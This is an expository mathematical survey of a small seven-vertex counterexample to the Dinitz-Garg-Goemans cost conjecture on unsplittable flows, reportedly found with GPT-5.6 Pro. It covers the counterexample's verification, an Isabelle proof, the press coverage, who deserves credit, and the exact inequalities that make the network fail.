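The same four flows are admissible whether the conjecture allows an increase of exactly D or requires a smaller one. Every load in an unsplittable flow is a sum of some of the numbers 15, 10 and 15, so it is a multiple of 5. The limits on the backbone are 39, 29 and 24, none of which is a multiple of 5, so no backbone load can equal its limit.

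The conjecture covers every fractional flow, so the counterexample would hold even if the planner could have started from a better one. But if each arc's capacity equals its load in the table, no other fractional flow fits within the capacities. The two arcs into t₁ then have capacities of 10 and 5, which add up to exactly its demand of 15, so both must be full. The same is true at t₂ and t₃, which fixes the amounts on all six routes.

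### The 1999 theorem on the same network

Four of the eight flows are admissible, which is consistent with the 1999 theorem, and the theorem's algorithm finds one of them. At the start, no terminal can move because no single arc into it carries its whole demand. Suppose the algorithm first follows the free route from s to t₂ and returns over the direct arc s→t₂. Shifting 4 units around this cycle empties w→t₂ and raises the load on s→t₂ to 10, the full demand, so the shipment to t₂ takes its paid route. A similar cycle through t₁ shifts 5 units and puts the shipment to t₁ on its paid route too.

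These two shifts lower the load on s→u from 24 to 15, all of it bound for t₃. The last cycle consists of the two routes from u to t₃, and the algorithm may go around it in either direction. Going forward over u→t₃ and back along the backbone shifts 10 units onto the free route, for a final cost of 60. Going the other way shifts 5 units onto the paid route, for a final cost of 90. Even the cheaper result costs 2 more than the fractional flow.

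### Why the graph is planar

The network can be drawn without crossings, as described earlier, because it is the complete graph on four vertices, which is planar, with extra vertices on three of its edges. If we ignore the directions of the arcs and replace each terminal, which touches exactly two arcs, with a single edge between its two neighbours, then t₁ becomes an edge between s and v, t₂ an edge between s and w, and t₃ an edge between u and w. Together with the backbone's edges s–u, u–v and v–w, these make six edges, one for each pair of the four remaining vertices.

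Each of the six pairs of the four vertices is now joined once, which gives the complete graph K₄. This graph is planar, and putting each terminal back in the middle of its edge creates no crossings, so the original network is also planar. It has no directed cycles because every arc leads forward in the order s, u, v, w, t₁, t₂, t₃.

The same reduction shows why the proof for series-parallel digraphs by Majthoub Almoghrabi, Skutella and Warode does not cover this network. K₄ is the smallest simple graph that cannot be built by joining pieces in series and in parallel, and no series-parallel network contains a copy of it, even one with extra vertices along its edges.

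Comparing the instance with the other partial proofs is a useful check, because an instance that contradicted a proved theorem would have to contain a mistake. This one contradicts none of them:

- Neither the proof for equal demands nor Skutella's proof for demands that divide one another applies, since 15 is not a multiple of 10.
- Skutella's bound for arbitrary demands, 2x(a) + D, allows loads up to 63, 43 and 33 on the backbone. Sending all three shipments for free puts 40, 40 and 25 there and costs nothing.
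- The theorem with costs for planar networks allows each load to differ from its fractional value by 2D, or 30. The limits on the backbone are then 54, 44 and 39, so all three shipments can again travel free. No load falls by more than 10.

### A program that finds the paths itself

A reader can check the table by hand in a few minutes, and Ge and colleagues' printed proof is one paragraph long. A person is most likely to make a mistake when listing the paths. The model's earlier candidates had failed at this step because shipments could switch between planned routes.

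Five days after the announcement, Koyar Afrasyab published a computer check along with *Independence-System Realisations in Single-Source Unsplittable Flow*. The program receives only the list of arcs, not the intended routes, so it would have found any hybrid path the designer had missed. It finds the six paths from the source to the terminals and then checks all eight unsplittable flows. It uses exact fractions, so rounding cannot create or hide an overload of one unit. It also confirms that the graph reduces to K₄.

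The same package contains a larger instance of Afrasyab's own and tests that deliberately damage it, for example by adding a bypass or creating a low-cost hybrid route, and confirm that the verifier then rejects it. The tests are useful because a program that accepted every input would also have accepted Rybin's network. Afrasyab bases the disproof on the reproduced instance and its exact check, not on the authority of the announcement.

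### The proof in Isabelle

Ramos and colleagues wrote the whole argument as a formal proof in Isabelle. Their document is dated 7 August 2026, but the entry's page in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public collection of Isabelle proofs, gives 22 July, the day of Rybin's announcement.

The proof begins by defining an instance as a set of shipments with positive demands, a list of permitted routes for each shipment, arcs with nonnegative capacities and costs, and a record of which routes use which arcs. It then defines the load and cost of fractional and unsplittable flows, and the largest demand. Two more definitions state the conjecture's conclusion in a weak version, which allows a load of up to x(a) + D on each arc a, and a strict version, which requires each load to be below that bound.

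These general definitions use a given list of routes and do not mention a graph, so they cannot by themselves reveal that a hybrid path is missing. If only the planned routes were listed, even the failed two-terminal example from the previous section would satisfy the formal definition of a counterexample.

Ramos and colleagues close this gap by defining the network separately and proving that the list of routes is complete. The proof file, *Theory Dinitz_Garg_Goemans_Counterexample*, gives the start and end of each of the nine arcs and defines paths recursively. The empty list of arcs is a path from any vertex to itself, and a longer list is a path if its first arc leaves the starting vertex and the remaining arcs form a path from that arc's end.

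The proof then classifies all paths, working from the terminals back to the source. No arc leaves a terminal, so only the empty path starts there. Including the empty path, 3 paths start at w, 5 at v, 7 at u and 10 at s. The 10 from s are the empty path, one path each to u, v and w, and two to each terminal. Isabelle uses this classification to derive the theorem that the paths from the source to each terminal are exactly its paid route and its free route.

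Isabelle then confirms that the fractional flow meets all three demands, that the largest demand is 15 and that the cost is 58. The capacities are set equal to the fractional loads, and a short lemma shows that the limit is therefore the same whether the allowance of 15 is measured from the capacity or from the fractional load. This is useful because the 1999 theorem also has a form stated in terms of capacities.

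The main argument follows the one by hand, in four steps:

1. Formulas give the load on each backbone arc in terms of which shipments travel free.
2. A check of all eight combinations shows that every flow within the limits has at least two paid shipments.
3. The cost of any unsplittable flow is 30 times the number of paid shipments.
4. Every unsplittable flow within the limits therefore costs at least 60, which is incompatible with a cost of at most 58.

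This refutes both the weak and strict versions, because any flow that satisfied the strict version would also satisfy the weak one.

The authors report using AI to help write the proofs. This does not weaken the result, since Isabelle checks each proof however it was written. Isabelle cannot check whether the definitions express the conjecture Goemans had in mind, so a sceptical reader should examine them. They are short and match the usual definitions, and the theorem about paths connects them to the actual network.

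For such a small instance, a formal proof adds little to the confidence a careful reader can get from the table of eight flows. Its main benefit is that it establishes exactly which statements are false and rules out an overlooked path or arithmetic error.

There seems to be no version for Lean, another widely used proof assistant, and no paper by Rybin on the counterexample. Researchers cite his post on X instead. *Weighted Equitability and Matroid-Constrained Discrepancy*, by four specialists in combinatorial optimisation, cites only the post when it states that Rybin disproved the conjecture with the help of AI. Ramos and colleagues also take the instance from the post. Afrasyab, like Ge and colleagues, cites both the post and the published conversation with the model. The proof is complete without a paper, because the two tables of routes and arcs contain all the data a reader needs to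 repeat it.

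## July and August 2026: how the disproof was received

Rybin announced the result on 22 July in a short post on X. He wrote that the "Dinitz-Garg-Goemans conjecture" was false and had been open for about 30 years, gave the two costs, 58 and 60, and linked to his conversation with GPT-5.6 Pro. Much of the newspaper coverage over the next few days, including two of its mistakes, came from this post.

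The story reached the front page of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and received 1,066 points, according to Enterprise DNA, which publishes a daily AI newsletter for businesses. It also spread to r/singularity, a Reddit forum. Zucker published an essay about it the next day, and the Russian site Life.ru reported it the same day. The Greek edition of HuffPost followed on 24 July and the Hungarian site PCWPlus on 26 July. The Moscow newspaper Вечерняя Москва took its story, *Российский математик опроверг существовавшую 30 лет гипотезу благодаря ChatGPT*, from the Telegram channel Mash. Neither Life.ru nor PCWPlus quoted a specialist in network flows.

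### Errors in the press

Rybin gave the conjecture's age as 30 years, and most reports repeated that figure or wrote "nearly 30". It was 26 and a half years old. Rybin later told HSE University that the problem had been open for 27 years, which is right counting from the 1999 theorem.

Nikitas, writing in the Greek HuffPost, wrongly called the Dinitz-Garg-Goemans conjecture one of the oldest open problems in graph theory. The cycle double cover conjecture, which OpenAI's model proved that same month, is older and dates from the 1970s.

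The other mistake that began with the post was the joint name, which makes the disproved conjecture sound like the theorem. Rybin added to the confusion in the HSE interview by saying that Dinitz, Garg and Goemans had proposed the conjecture together. He also said that, according to their theorem, keeping shipments whole makes the load "only slightly greater", but the theorem allows the load on every arc to increase by up to the size of the largest shipment, which can be many times what the arc carried before. PCWPlus handled this better than most. It used the joint name but explained that the three had proved the result about load in 1999 and that the related claim about cost had stayed open.

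Life.ru wrote that the problem had become known from HSE's register of diplomas. That can't be right, since Skutella had published the conjecture some 25 years earlier. Perhaps the reporter used the register to look up Rybin's degree. The article sensibly warned that the discovery offers no ready way to clear traffic jams. It also said that developers of routing software must now allow for cases where moving from an ideal plan to real routes unavoidably adds cost or load.

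Several reports also called the result unverified. Life.ru wrote on 23 July that anyone could apparently check the example by direct calculation, but that it had not yet gone through peer review or formal verification. This may have been accurate that day, since it is unclear when the Isabelle proof became public. The proof's archive entry is dated earlier than its document.

PCWPlus was more cautious three days later. Its headline said that ChatGPT "may have" refuted the conjecture, and the article said that independent mathematicians needed to examine the example before the matter was settled. Such caution is less necessary here than for a long proof, where a gap can stay hidden for months, because the whole argument consists of adding up the loads of eight routings. The article mentioned that the example was finite and could be checked by direct calculation, so its author could have asked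 any mathematician to check it before publication. Afrasyab's computer check appeared the next day, and an article that still calls the result unverified is out of date.

### What specialists said

The people most closely connected with the conjecture seem to have made no public statement about its disproof. They include Dinitz, Garg, Goemans and Skutella, as well as Traub, Vargas Koch and Zenklusen, who came closest to proving the planar case. Their silence is weak evidence of what they think, since mathematicians often react in private or in their next paper.

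Rybin told HSE University that many colleagues who work on flows in graphs had emailed him, including researchers at MIT and other leading universities. He did not name them or describe what they wrote, so it is unclear whether they included Goemans, who works at MIT.

In August, *Weighted Equitability and Matroid-Constrained Discrepancy* briefly noted in its background that Rybin had disproved Goemans' conjecture, "assisted by AI". The same paragraph reported that Muffatti, also with the help of AI, had very recently disproved a related conjecture by Liu and Reis. The paper expressed no doubt about either disproof.

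When asked about the counterexample's significance, Rybin said it mattered for logistics and the management of internet traffic as well as for mathematics. Its practical importance is easy to overstate. His network shows that a guarantee many had hoped for does not exist, but it gives planners no new method, and the loss in his example is 2 units of cost in 58. Rybin also predicted that the result would renew interest in the problem, and it soon did. By November, Afrasyab had built a general theory on his seven-vertex network, and so had Ge and colleagues.

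He concluded that mathematicians should be more ambitious and use AI on much harder problems. According to PCWPlus, he did not think it would soon make them unnecessary. One counterexample is enough to refute a conjecture, and systems that can try many possibilities for hours are especially good at looking for one. People are still needed to recognise that a problem matters, check the answer and place it within mathematics. Rybin did the first two himself but left most of the third to others, since he wrote no paper.

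### What a bare counterexample is worth

Two days before Rybin's post, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, posted a counterexample to a much more famous conjecture, the Jacobian conjecture. Claude Fable 5 had found the counterexample, which is a function in three dimensions. The conjecture concerns functions built from polynomials that move the points of space around. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a function stretches or squeezes space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial function can always move every point back.

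As with Rybin's network, the key property of Alpöge's function is easy to check. The function sends both (0, 2, −16) and (1, −1, 5) to (0, 2, 0), so it has no inverse. Confirming that the determinant is −2 everywhere takes a little more algebra.

Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* collects several mathematicians' comments on this result, and their reasons are also relevant to Rybin's. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London thought it was probably the biggest conjecture in which AI had played a significant role. Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University was less impressed, because finding one counterexample is a much smaller achievement than a proof would have been. He wanted to learn something from the answer, and compared the result to a tablet from heaven that reads "Cancer can be cured". Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago, who had suggested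 the problem to Alpöge, said the example gives the "how" without the "why".

Ge and colleagues report that readers of Rybin's post asked what was special about the graph, which ideas had led the model to it, and why nobody had found such a small example before. The published conversation only partly shows which ideas led the model to the graph.

Still, the network explains more than a formula does. Its table of eight routings shows that the cost must rise because any two shipments that travel free overload an arc of the backbone. But the table does not show which features of the network are necessary, or whether other networks fail in the same way. Blumberg's objection therefore applies to the network too, though less strongly than to the function.

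### Could an ordinary program have found it?

Some of the replies to Rybin asked whether a deterministic program would have searched more efficiently than a language model. The size of the example makes this a natural question. Suppose a programmer already had the right graph and tried every whole-number demand up to 15, with every way to divide it into whole units between the paid and the free route. A demand of d can be divided in d + 1 ways, which gives

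2 + 3 + … + 16 = 135

possibilities per terminal, and 135³, or about 2.5 million, for all three. A linear program would supply the costs, and each test involves only eight routings, so an ordinary computer could run through the whole list. Rybin's instance is on it.

But the programmer would not have known which graph to use. If seven vertices are in a fixed order and all arcs point forward, there are 21 possible arcs and 293,930 ways to choose nine of them. Many of these choices are useless or duplicates, and a good program would skip them. Nobody knew beforehand, though, that seven vertices, nine arcs and three terminals would be enough, or that the demands could be so small. A search that picks its numbers at random does far worse. Ge and colleagues calculate that even on the right graph, only about one part in 1.2 million of the possibilities works.

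A carefully designed program could therefore probably have found a counterexample, but no one seems to have published a serious attempt at such a search before July 2026. The contrast between such a program and a language model is also not clear-cut, because GPT-5.6 Pro itself ran exact tests on thousands of small networks. None of them gave a counterexample, and more testing alone did not lead it from there to the right graph.

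### Who is the author?

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, asked who the author of the result is. Headline writers had already differed on whom to credit. In Russia, Life.ru and Вечерняя Москва wrote that a mathematician had refuted the conjecture with or thanks to ChatGPT. In Greece and Hungary, where Rybin was not local news, the headlines credited ChatGPT and did not mention him.

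Researchers divide the credit more carefully, but not all in the same way. *Weighted Equitability and Matroid-Constrained Discrepancy* says that Rybin disproved the conjecture with AI assistance. *Independence-System Realisations in Single-Source Unsplittable Flow* credits him with announcing a counterexample "obtained in a shared GPT-5.6 Pro investigation". Ge and colleagues similarly write that he announced a counterexample produced by an interaction with ChatGPT. Ramos and colleagues name only Rybin in their abstract, although they disclose that AI assisted their own work.

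These descriptions differ because the usual roles of an author were divided. An author normally has the idea, works it out, and takes responsibility if it is wrong. Here the model produced the network, but only Rybin could take responsibility for it, which he did by checking it and publishing it under his own name. Nikitas reports that Rybin had also spent many weeks on the problem before he turned to ChatGPT. That work may explain why he chose this problem and recognised a correct answer, but it isn't visible in the prompts. "Assisted by AI" correctly leaves responsibility with Rybin but understates the model's role in finding the example. The wording in Afrasyab's and Ge's papers is closer to the record.

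Sixteen mathematicians had already published the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics after an OpenAI model helped to solve a problem of Paul Erdős in May. The International Mathematical Union endorses the declaration. Under its recommendations, as Smithsonian Magazine summarises them, researchers should disclose their use of AI, credit earlier work properly, publish in peer-reviewed outlets, and not announce claims before other mathematicians can evaluate them through formal channels.

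Rybin went well beyond the first of these requirements by publishing the entire conversation. He did not meet the others, because his announcement came without a paper, peer review or an account of the partial proofs since 2000. The rule against early announcements mainly protects people from claims they cannot judge, so it matters less for a claim they can check quickly. Still, if there had been a paper, a referee who knew the field would probably have corrected the errors in the conjecture's name and age before newspapers in several countries repeated them.

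The mathematician Thomas Bloom praised the cycle double cover proof but made the same complaint about its lack of citations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*.

### Imitators

The prompts were public and contained little mathematics, so others could try the same thing immediately. Within a day, Jared Zoneraich, a founder of the software company PromptLayer, reported that he had used Devin, an agent that writes and runs code with little supervision, to get results on other graph problems. Enterprise DNA wrote that someone had set five Devin agents to work in parallel on further open problems within hours of reading the transcript, but said it could not confirm the number.

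Will Depue, who has worked at OpenAI, objected to the claim over which models had done the work. An agent such as Devin is software that gives a language model tools and instructions and lets it work for a long time, but the mathematical ability comes largely from the model. A success "with Devin" could therefore be due to the agent's design, or only to a model that would have done as well in a plain chat window. Rybin's result is less open to this doubt because he named the model and used it directly.

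Reports of this kind also tend to leave out the failures. Solving one problem out of ten is more impressive than solving one out of a thousand. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) made this point about OpenAI's announcement, around 1 August, of solutions to ten problems whose main result had not improved for at least a decade. OpenAI said each had cost less than $2,000, but did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. Rybin did mention that he had tried the cost conjecture with two earlier models without success.

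### Among the AI results of that summer

The disproof came in the middle of a run of results, several of them on better-known problems. On 20 May OpenAI announced a counterexample to Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. It came from an internal model that the public could not use, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* points out. Outside experts checked the proof but saw only an edited version of the model's reasoning, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. The cycle double cover proof came from a model that OpenAI was releasing to the public, and the company published the prompt, but readers still need to be able to follow an argument in graph theory to judge the proof. Alpöge's function is as easy to check as Rybin's network, but it came from an employee of the company that made the model. Rybin's result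 combined a model that anyone could pay to use, a public transcript that includes the failed rounds, and a counterexample that a patient reader can check in minutes.

| Result | Announced by | Model | What checking it involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance, May | OpenAI | internal | following a proof |
| Cycle double cover, July | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | following a short proof |
| Jacobian conjecture, 20 July | Alpöge, of Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | some algebra |
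| Cost conjecture, 22 July | Rybin | GPT-5.6 Pro | adding up eight routings |
| Ten older problems, about 1 August | OpenAI | internal version of Astra | running proofs in Lean |

The two graph problems of July also involved different ways of using a model. Scientific American reported that, for the cycle double cover conjecture, OpenAI instructed the model to divide the work among as many as 64 agents and to spend at least eight hours before giving up. According to The Decoder, it took just under an hour. Rybin worked on the Dinitz-Garg-Goemans conjecture in a single conversation of more than five hours.

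Noga Alon of Princeton University called the cycle double cover proof surprisingly short. Andrew Sutherland of MIT suggested that such problems stay open partly because experts and students spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, which preserves the reputation. He expected language models to find more easy solutions to supposedly hard problems. He was speaking before Rybin's post and about a different conjecture, but his description fits the seven-vertex network well, since it went unnoticed for 26 years.

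## August to November 2026: the exact conditions for failure

Ge and colleagues, who work in Hong Kong and Beijing, determined exactly which demands, fractional flows and costs turn the graph of Rybin's network into a counterexample. The conditions are four inequalities. Three ensure that any two shipments overload the backbone if both travel at no cost. The fourth requires the shares of the demands that the fractional flow sends at no cost to add up to more than one.

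### Routings as corners of a cube

Three numbers (y₁, y₂, y₃) describe an unsplittable routing, where yᵢ is 1 if the shipment to tᵢ takes its free route and 0 if it takes its paid route. The eight unsplittable flows are the corners of a cube with side 1. The fractional flow is also a point in this cube, with coordinates α₁, α₂ and α₃, the shares of the three demands that take their free routes. In Rybin's instance this point is (1/3, 2/5, 1/3).

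Suppose for now that only the paid routes cost anything, and let Kᵢ be the cost of sending the whole shipment to tᵢ by its paid route. An unsplittable flow costs the sum of Kᵢ(1 − yᵢ), and the fractional flow costs the sum of Kᵢ(1 − αᵢ). The unsplittable flow is therefore more expensive by

K₁(α₁ − y₁) + K₂(α₂ − y₂) + K₃(α₃ − y₃).

For a counterexample, this number must be positive at every admissible corner.

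The convex hull of the admissible corners is the set of all their weighted averages. Ge and colleagues call it the *conflict polytope*. If the point α lies in it, the averaging argument for the convex-combination form of the conjecture rules out a counterexample. If α lies outside, a plane separates it from the polytope, and the coefficients in the plane's equation can serve as the costs K₁, K₂ and K₃. So a fractional flow on this graph belongs to a counterexample exactly when α lies outside the conflict polytope. The test now involves three coordinates instead of nine arc loads.

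### Why only the paid routes need costs

That argument has two gaps, and one observation closes both. It assumed that the free routes cost nothing, and it did not rule out a separating plane with negative coefficients, which cannot be costs.

The earlier formula for the difference in cost between an unsplittable flow and the fractional one still holds when all nine arcs can have any nonnegative unit costs, with Kᵢ replaced by Δᵢ. Here Δᵢ is the cost of sending the whole shipment to tᵢ by its paid route minus the cost of sending it by its "free" route. The arc costs affect the gap only through these three differences. For example, if we charge 1 per unit on the backbone arc v→w in Rybin's network and raise the unit costs on s→t₂ and u→t₃ by 1 to match, the fractional flow costs 83 and the cheapest admissible unsplittable flow costs 85. The gap is still 2, as it was when the two flows cost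 58 and 60.

If a difference Δᵢ is negative, meaning the "free" route is the more expensive one, we can replace it with zero and still have a counterexample. Moving a shipment from its free route to its paid one never makes an admissible flow inadmissible. It raises the load only on the paid route's own arc, which carries nothing else, so that load is at most D. If we move every shipment with a negative difference to its paid route, starting from any admissible flow, the result is therefore admissible, and in a counterexample it costs more than the fractional flow. Each moved shipment contributes Δᵢαᵢ to this gap, which is at most zero, so the other shipments must account for a positive gap by themselves.

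The remaining numbers are all nonnegative. Dividing each by its demand gives a unit cost for the corresponding paid arc, and every other arc can have cost zero.

### Five possible shapes

Which corners are admissible depends on the backbone. Let gᵢ = αᵢdᵢ be the amount that the fractional flow sends free to tᵢ. The limits on the three shared arcs become

s→u: d₁y₁ + d₂y₂ ≤ g₁ + g₂ + D,

u→v: d₁y₁ + d₂y₂ + d₃y₃ ≤ g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + D,

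v→w: d₂y₂ + d₃y₃ ≤ g₂ + g₃ + D.

The shipment to t₃ does not appear in the condition for s→u because both of its routes cross that arc, so d₃ is on both sides and cancels.

If at most one shipment travels free, every left side is at most a single demand, and therefore at most D. The corner (0, 0, 0) and its three neighbours are thus always admissible, and the shape of the polytope depends on which of the other four corners are admissible. Two terminals *collide* if it is inadmissible to send both of their shipments free and the third by its paid route.

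| Colliding pairs | Conflict polytope | Boundary inside the cube | Share of the cube's volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| none, and all three may go free | the whole cube | none | 1 |
| none, but all three together overload an arc | cube with one corner cut off | y₁ + y₂ + y₃ = 2 | 5/6 |
| one pair i, j | triangular prism | yᵢ + yⱼ = 1 | 1/2 |
| two pairs | pyramid on a square base | yᵢ + yⱼ = 1 for each pair | 1/3 |
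| all three pairs | tetrahedron | y₁ + y₂ + y₃ = 1 | 1/6 |

In Rybin's instance all three pairs collide, so the polytope is the tetrahedron. The coordinates of every point on its sloping face add up to 1. The coordinates of (1/3, 2/5, 1/3) add up to 16/15, so this point lies outside the tetrahedron, about 0.04 beyond that face.

### The four inequalities

Ge and colleagues prove that, for given demands and a given fractional flow on this graph, some nonnegative costs produce a counterexample if and only if all four of these inequalities hold:

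d₁ + d₂ > g₁ + g₂ + D,

d₁ + d₃ > g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + D,

d₂ + d₃ > g₂ + g₃ + D,

g₁/d₁ + g₂/d₂ + g₃/d₃ > 1.

The top three conditions mean that t₁ and t₂ collide on s→u, t₁ and t₃ on u→v, and t₂ and t₃ on v→w. No other arc needs checking. For example, if the shipments to t₁ and t₂ take their free routes, they put the same load on u→v as on s→u, apart from the goods for t₃, and the condition for u→v is looser by g₃. On v→w only the shipment to t₂ counts, and one shipment always fits.

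With Rybin's numbers, D is 15 and the free amounts are 5, 4 and 5:

| Inequality | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|
| t₁ and t₂ collide on s→u | 15 + 10 = 25 | 5 + 4 + 15 = 24 |
| t₁ and t₃ collide on u→v | 15 + 15 = 30 | 5 + 4 + 5 + 15 = 29 |
| t₂ and t₃ collide on v→w | 10 + 15 = 25 | 4 + 5 + 15 = 24 |
| free shares exceed one | 1/3 + 2/5 + 1/3 = 16/15 | 1 |

The four inequalities are enough. If they hold, we can choose unit costs so that sending a whole shipment by its paid route always costs K. Since every pair collides, at most one shipment can travel free, so every admissible unsplittable flow costs at least 2K. The fractional flow costs K(3 − α₁ − α₂ − α₃), which is less than 2K because the shares add up to more than one. With K = 30, this gives Rybin's costs of 60 and 58.

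To prove that they are necessary, we have to show that if some pair does not collide, then α lies inside the conflict polytope, so no choice of costs can give a counterexample. The proof uses the fact, from the two-terminal case described earlier, that if tᵢ and tⱼ collide, then αᵢ + αⱼ < 1. The same calculation works for t₁ and t₃, since dropping g₂ from the right side of their inequality only weakens it.

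Suppose first that t₂ collides with both t₁ and t₃, but t₁ and t₃ do not collide with each other. The planner draws a random number between 0 and 1 and applies three rules:

- Send the shipment to t₂ free if the number is below α₂.
- Send the shipment to t₁ free if the number is above 1 − α₁.
- Send the shipment to t₃ free if the number is above 1 − α₃.

The shipment to each tᵢ travels free with probability αᵢ. Because α₂ is less than both 1 − α₁ and 1 − α₃, the shipment to t₂ never travels free together with another. The shipments to t₁ and t₃ sometimes travel free together, which is allowed. So α is an average of admissible corners. With the terminals renamed, the same rules cover any two colliding pairs. They also cover a single colliding pair, because the colliding terminals can be put at opposite ends of the interval. Ge and colleagues use a general theorem about bipartite graphs for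 this step, but with three terminals one random number is enough.

Next, suppose that no pair collides. If all three shipments can also travel free together, the polytope is the whole cube and contains α. If they cannot, the overload must be on u→v, because the other two backbone arcs carry no more than they would with one of the admissible pairs. Rearranging the condition for u→v then gives

(d₁ − g₁) + (d₂ − g₂) + (d₃ − g₃) > D.

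The left side is the total amount the fractional flow sends by paid routes. No demand is larger than D, so dividing each amount by its own demand instead of by D cannot make the total smaller. The paid shares therefore add up to more than one and the free shares to less than two, so α lies inside the cube with its corner cut off.

In the only remaining case, all three pairs collide. The polytope is then the tetrahedron, and α lies outside it exactly when α₁ + α₂ + α₃ > 1, which completes the proof.

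Every colliding pair forces αᵢ + αⱼ < 1. These conditions are enough to put α inside the polytope when there are one or two collisions, but not when there are three. For example, the point (0.49, 0.49, 0.49) satisfies all of them but lies outside the polytope, because its coordinates add up to 1.47 and a planner can never send more than one whole shipment free.

Afrasyab had described the same mechanism in July, using graph theory, in *Independence-System Realisations in Single-Source Unsplittable Flow*. If we draw a line between any two terminals that collide, the shipments that may travel free together form a *stable set*, a set of points with no lines between them. For graphs without odd cycles, conditions on pairs describe all possible averages of stable sets. An odd cycle needs an extra condition, and the triangle is the smallest odd cycle. The note extends the idea to longer odd cycles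 and to more general patterns of conflict.

### The model's symmetric version

The three inequalities that GPT-5.6 Pro stated follow from these four when t₁ and t₃ have the same demand and the same free share. After scaling the demands, let d₁ = d₃ = D = 1 and d₂ = β, with β ≤ 1. Let t₁ and t₃ each have free share r, and let t₂ have free share q. The free amounts are then r, βq and r.

The collision of t₁ and t₂ requires 1 + β > r + βq + 1, which simplifies to β(1 − q) > r. The collision of t₂ and t₃ gives the same inequality. For t₁ and t₃ the condition is 2 > 2r + βq + 1. So the four inequalities reduce to three:

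β(1 − q) > r,

2r + βq < 1,

2r + q > 1.

Of the bottom two conditions, one requires the total amount of free goods to be small, and the other requires the total free share to be large. If β were 1, they would contradict each other, which agrees with the proof that equal demands never give a counterexample. With a smaller β, they can both hold, because goods for t₂ then take up less of the backbone for the same share.

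For β = 2/3, the solutions (q, r) are the points inside the triangle with corners (0, 1/2), (1, 0) and (1/2, 1/3). The model's answer uses q = 2/5 and r = 1/3, so the three inequalities become 2/5 > 1/3, 14/15 < 1 and 16/15 > 1. With this q, any r strictly between 3/10 and 11/30 would work, and 1/3 is the midpoint of that range.

Multiplying all amounts by 15, the smallest factor that makes them whole numbers, gives the amounts in the published instance. The demands 1, 2/3 and 1 become 15, 10 and 15, and the free amounts 1/3, 4/15 and 1/3 become 5, 4 and 5. Setting the total cost of every paid route to 30 then gives the unit costs 2, 3 and 2.

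### Which demands can work

The four inequalities also determine which demands allow a counterexample at all, if the planner may choose the fractional flow and the costs freely. Let S, M and D be the demands in increasing order, and write ρ = S/D and σ = M/D. Ge and colleagues prove that a counterexample exists exactly when the smallest demand is at t₂ and

1/2 < ρ < 1 and σ > ρ²/(3ρ − ρ² − 1).

The smallest demand is at t₂ because the free route to t₂ uses the entire backbone. Every unit that the fractional flow sends along this route raises the limits on all three shared arcs, which makes all three collisions harder to achieve. A unit sent free to t₁ or t₃ affects the conditions on only two arcs. Each unit sent free to t₂ must therefore add as much as possible to the total share, and it adds 1/d₂, which is largest when d₂ is small.

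A short argument rules out the other two positions. Let G = g₁ + g₂ + g₃ be the total amount that travels free.

If M is at t₂, the outer demands are D and S. The collision of t₁ and t₃ requires D + S > G + D, so G < S. Since no demand is smaller than S, the free shares add up to at most G/S, which is less than one.

If D is at t₂, suppose that M is at t₁ and S is at t₃. The reverse case is the same with the ends exchanged. The collisions of t₃ with t₁ and with t₂ give G < M + S − D and g₂ + g₃ < S. The free shares then satisfy

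g₁/M + g₂/D + g₃/S ≤ G/M + (g₂ + g₃)(1/S − 1/M) < 2 − D/M ≤ 1.

In both cases the total share is less than one, so no counterexample exists.

With S at t₂, put D at t₁ and M at t₃, and scale D to 1. The three collisions become

g₁ + g₂ < ρ,

g₁ + g₂ + g₃ < σ,

g₂ + g₃ < ρ + σ − 1.

If ρ > 1/2, multiply these lines by 1/ρ − 1/σ, 1 + 1/σ − 1/ρ and 1/ρ − 1 respectively. None of these multipliers is negative, and when we add the results, the left side is exactly the total free share g₁ + g₂/ρ + g₃/σ. The right side gives the bound

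4 − ρ − 1/ρ − ρ/σ.

Flows with free amounts slightly below 1 − ρ, 2ρ − 1 and σ − ρ come arbitrarily close to this bound. A counterexample therefore exists exactly when the bound exceeds one, and rearranging this gives the condition on σ. If ρ ≤ 1/2, a different weighted sum shows that the total share never exceeds one. For example, when the outer demands are equal, adding 1/ρ − 1 times the bottom line to the top one is enough.

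The condition on σ is weakest at ρ = 2/3, where σ must exceed 0.8. At ρ = 0.55 it must exceed about 0.87, and at ρ = 0.9 about 0.91. The largest demand must therefore be less than 1.25 times the second largest, and the smallest must be more than half the largest. Rybin's demands have ρ = 2/3, so with 15 at one end and 10 in the middle, any demand above 12 and up to 15 would work at the other end.

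When the outer demands are equal, ρ can take any value strictly between 1/2 and 1. Earlier proofs had already covered both endpoints. At ρ = 1 all demands are equal. At ρ = 1/2 they are in the ratio 2:1:2, so the smaller demand divides the larger ones and Skutella's theorem applies.

For demands of 15, 10 and 15, the extreme free amounts are 5, 5 and 5, and all three pairs of free shipments fit exactly. Rybin's fractional flow sends one unit less to t₂ along its free route. This lowers the limit on every backbone arc by one, so none of the three pairs fits any longer. The total share falls from 7/6 to 16/15, which is still enough.

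The bound on the total share also limits the extra cost of keeping shipments whole on this graph. If the three paid routes cost the same for a whole shipment, the cheapest admissible unsplittable flow costs 2/(3 − α₁ − α₂ − α₃) times as much as the fractional flow. The total share is always below 4 − 2√2, or about 1.17, and approaches this bound with equal outer demands and ρ = 1/√2. The extra cost is therefore below 9.4%. In Rybin's instance it is 3.4%.

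### Why the paid arcs must start where they do

Ge and colleagues also asked whether a slightly different graph would have worked. They removed the three paid arcs from Rybin's network, which leaves an *arborescence*, a directed tree with exactly one path from the source to each vertex. It consists of the backbone s→u→v→w and the arcs v→t₁, w→t₂ and w→t₃. Each shipment has only one possible path, so every fractional flow is already unsplittable and the conjecture holds trivially.

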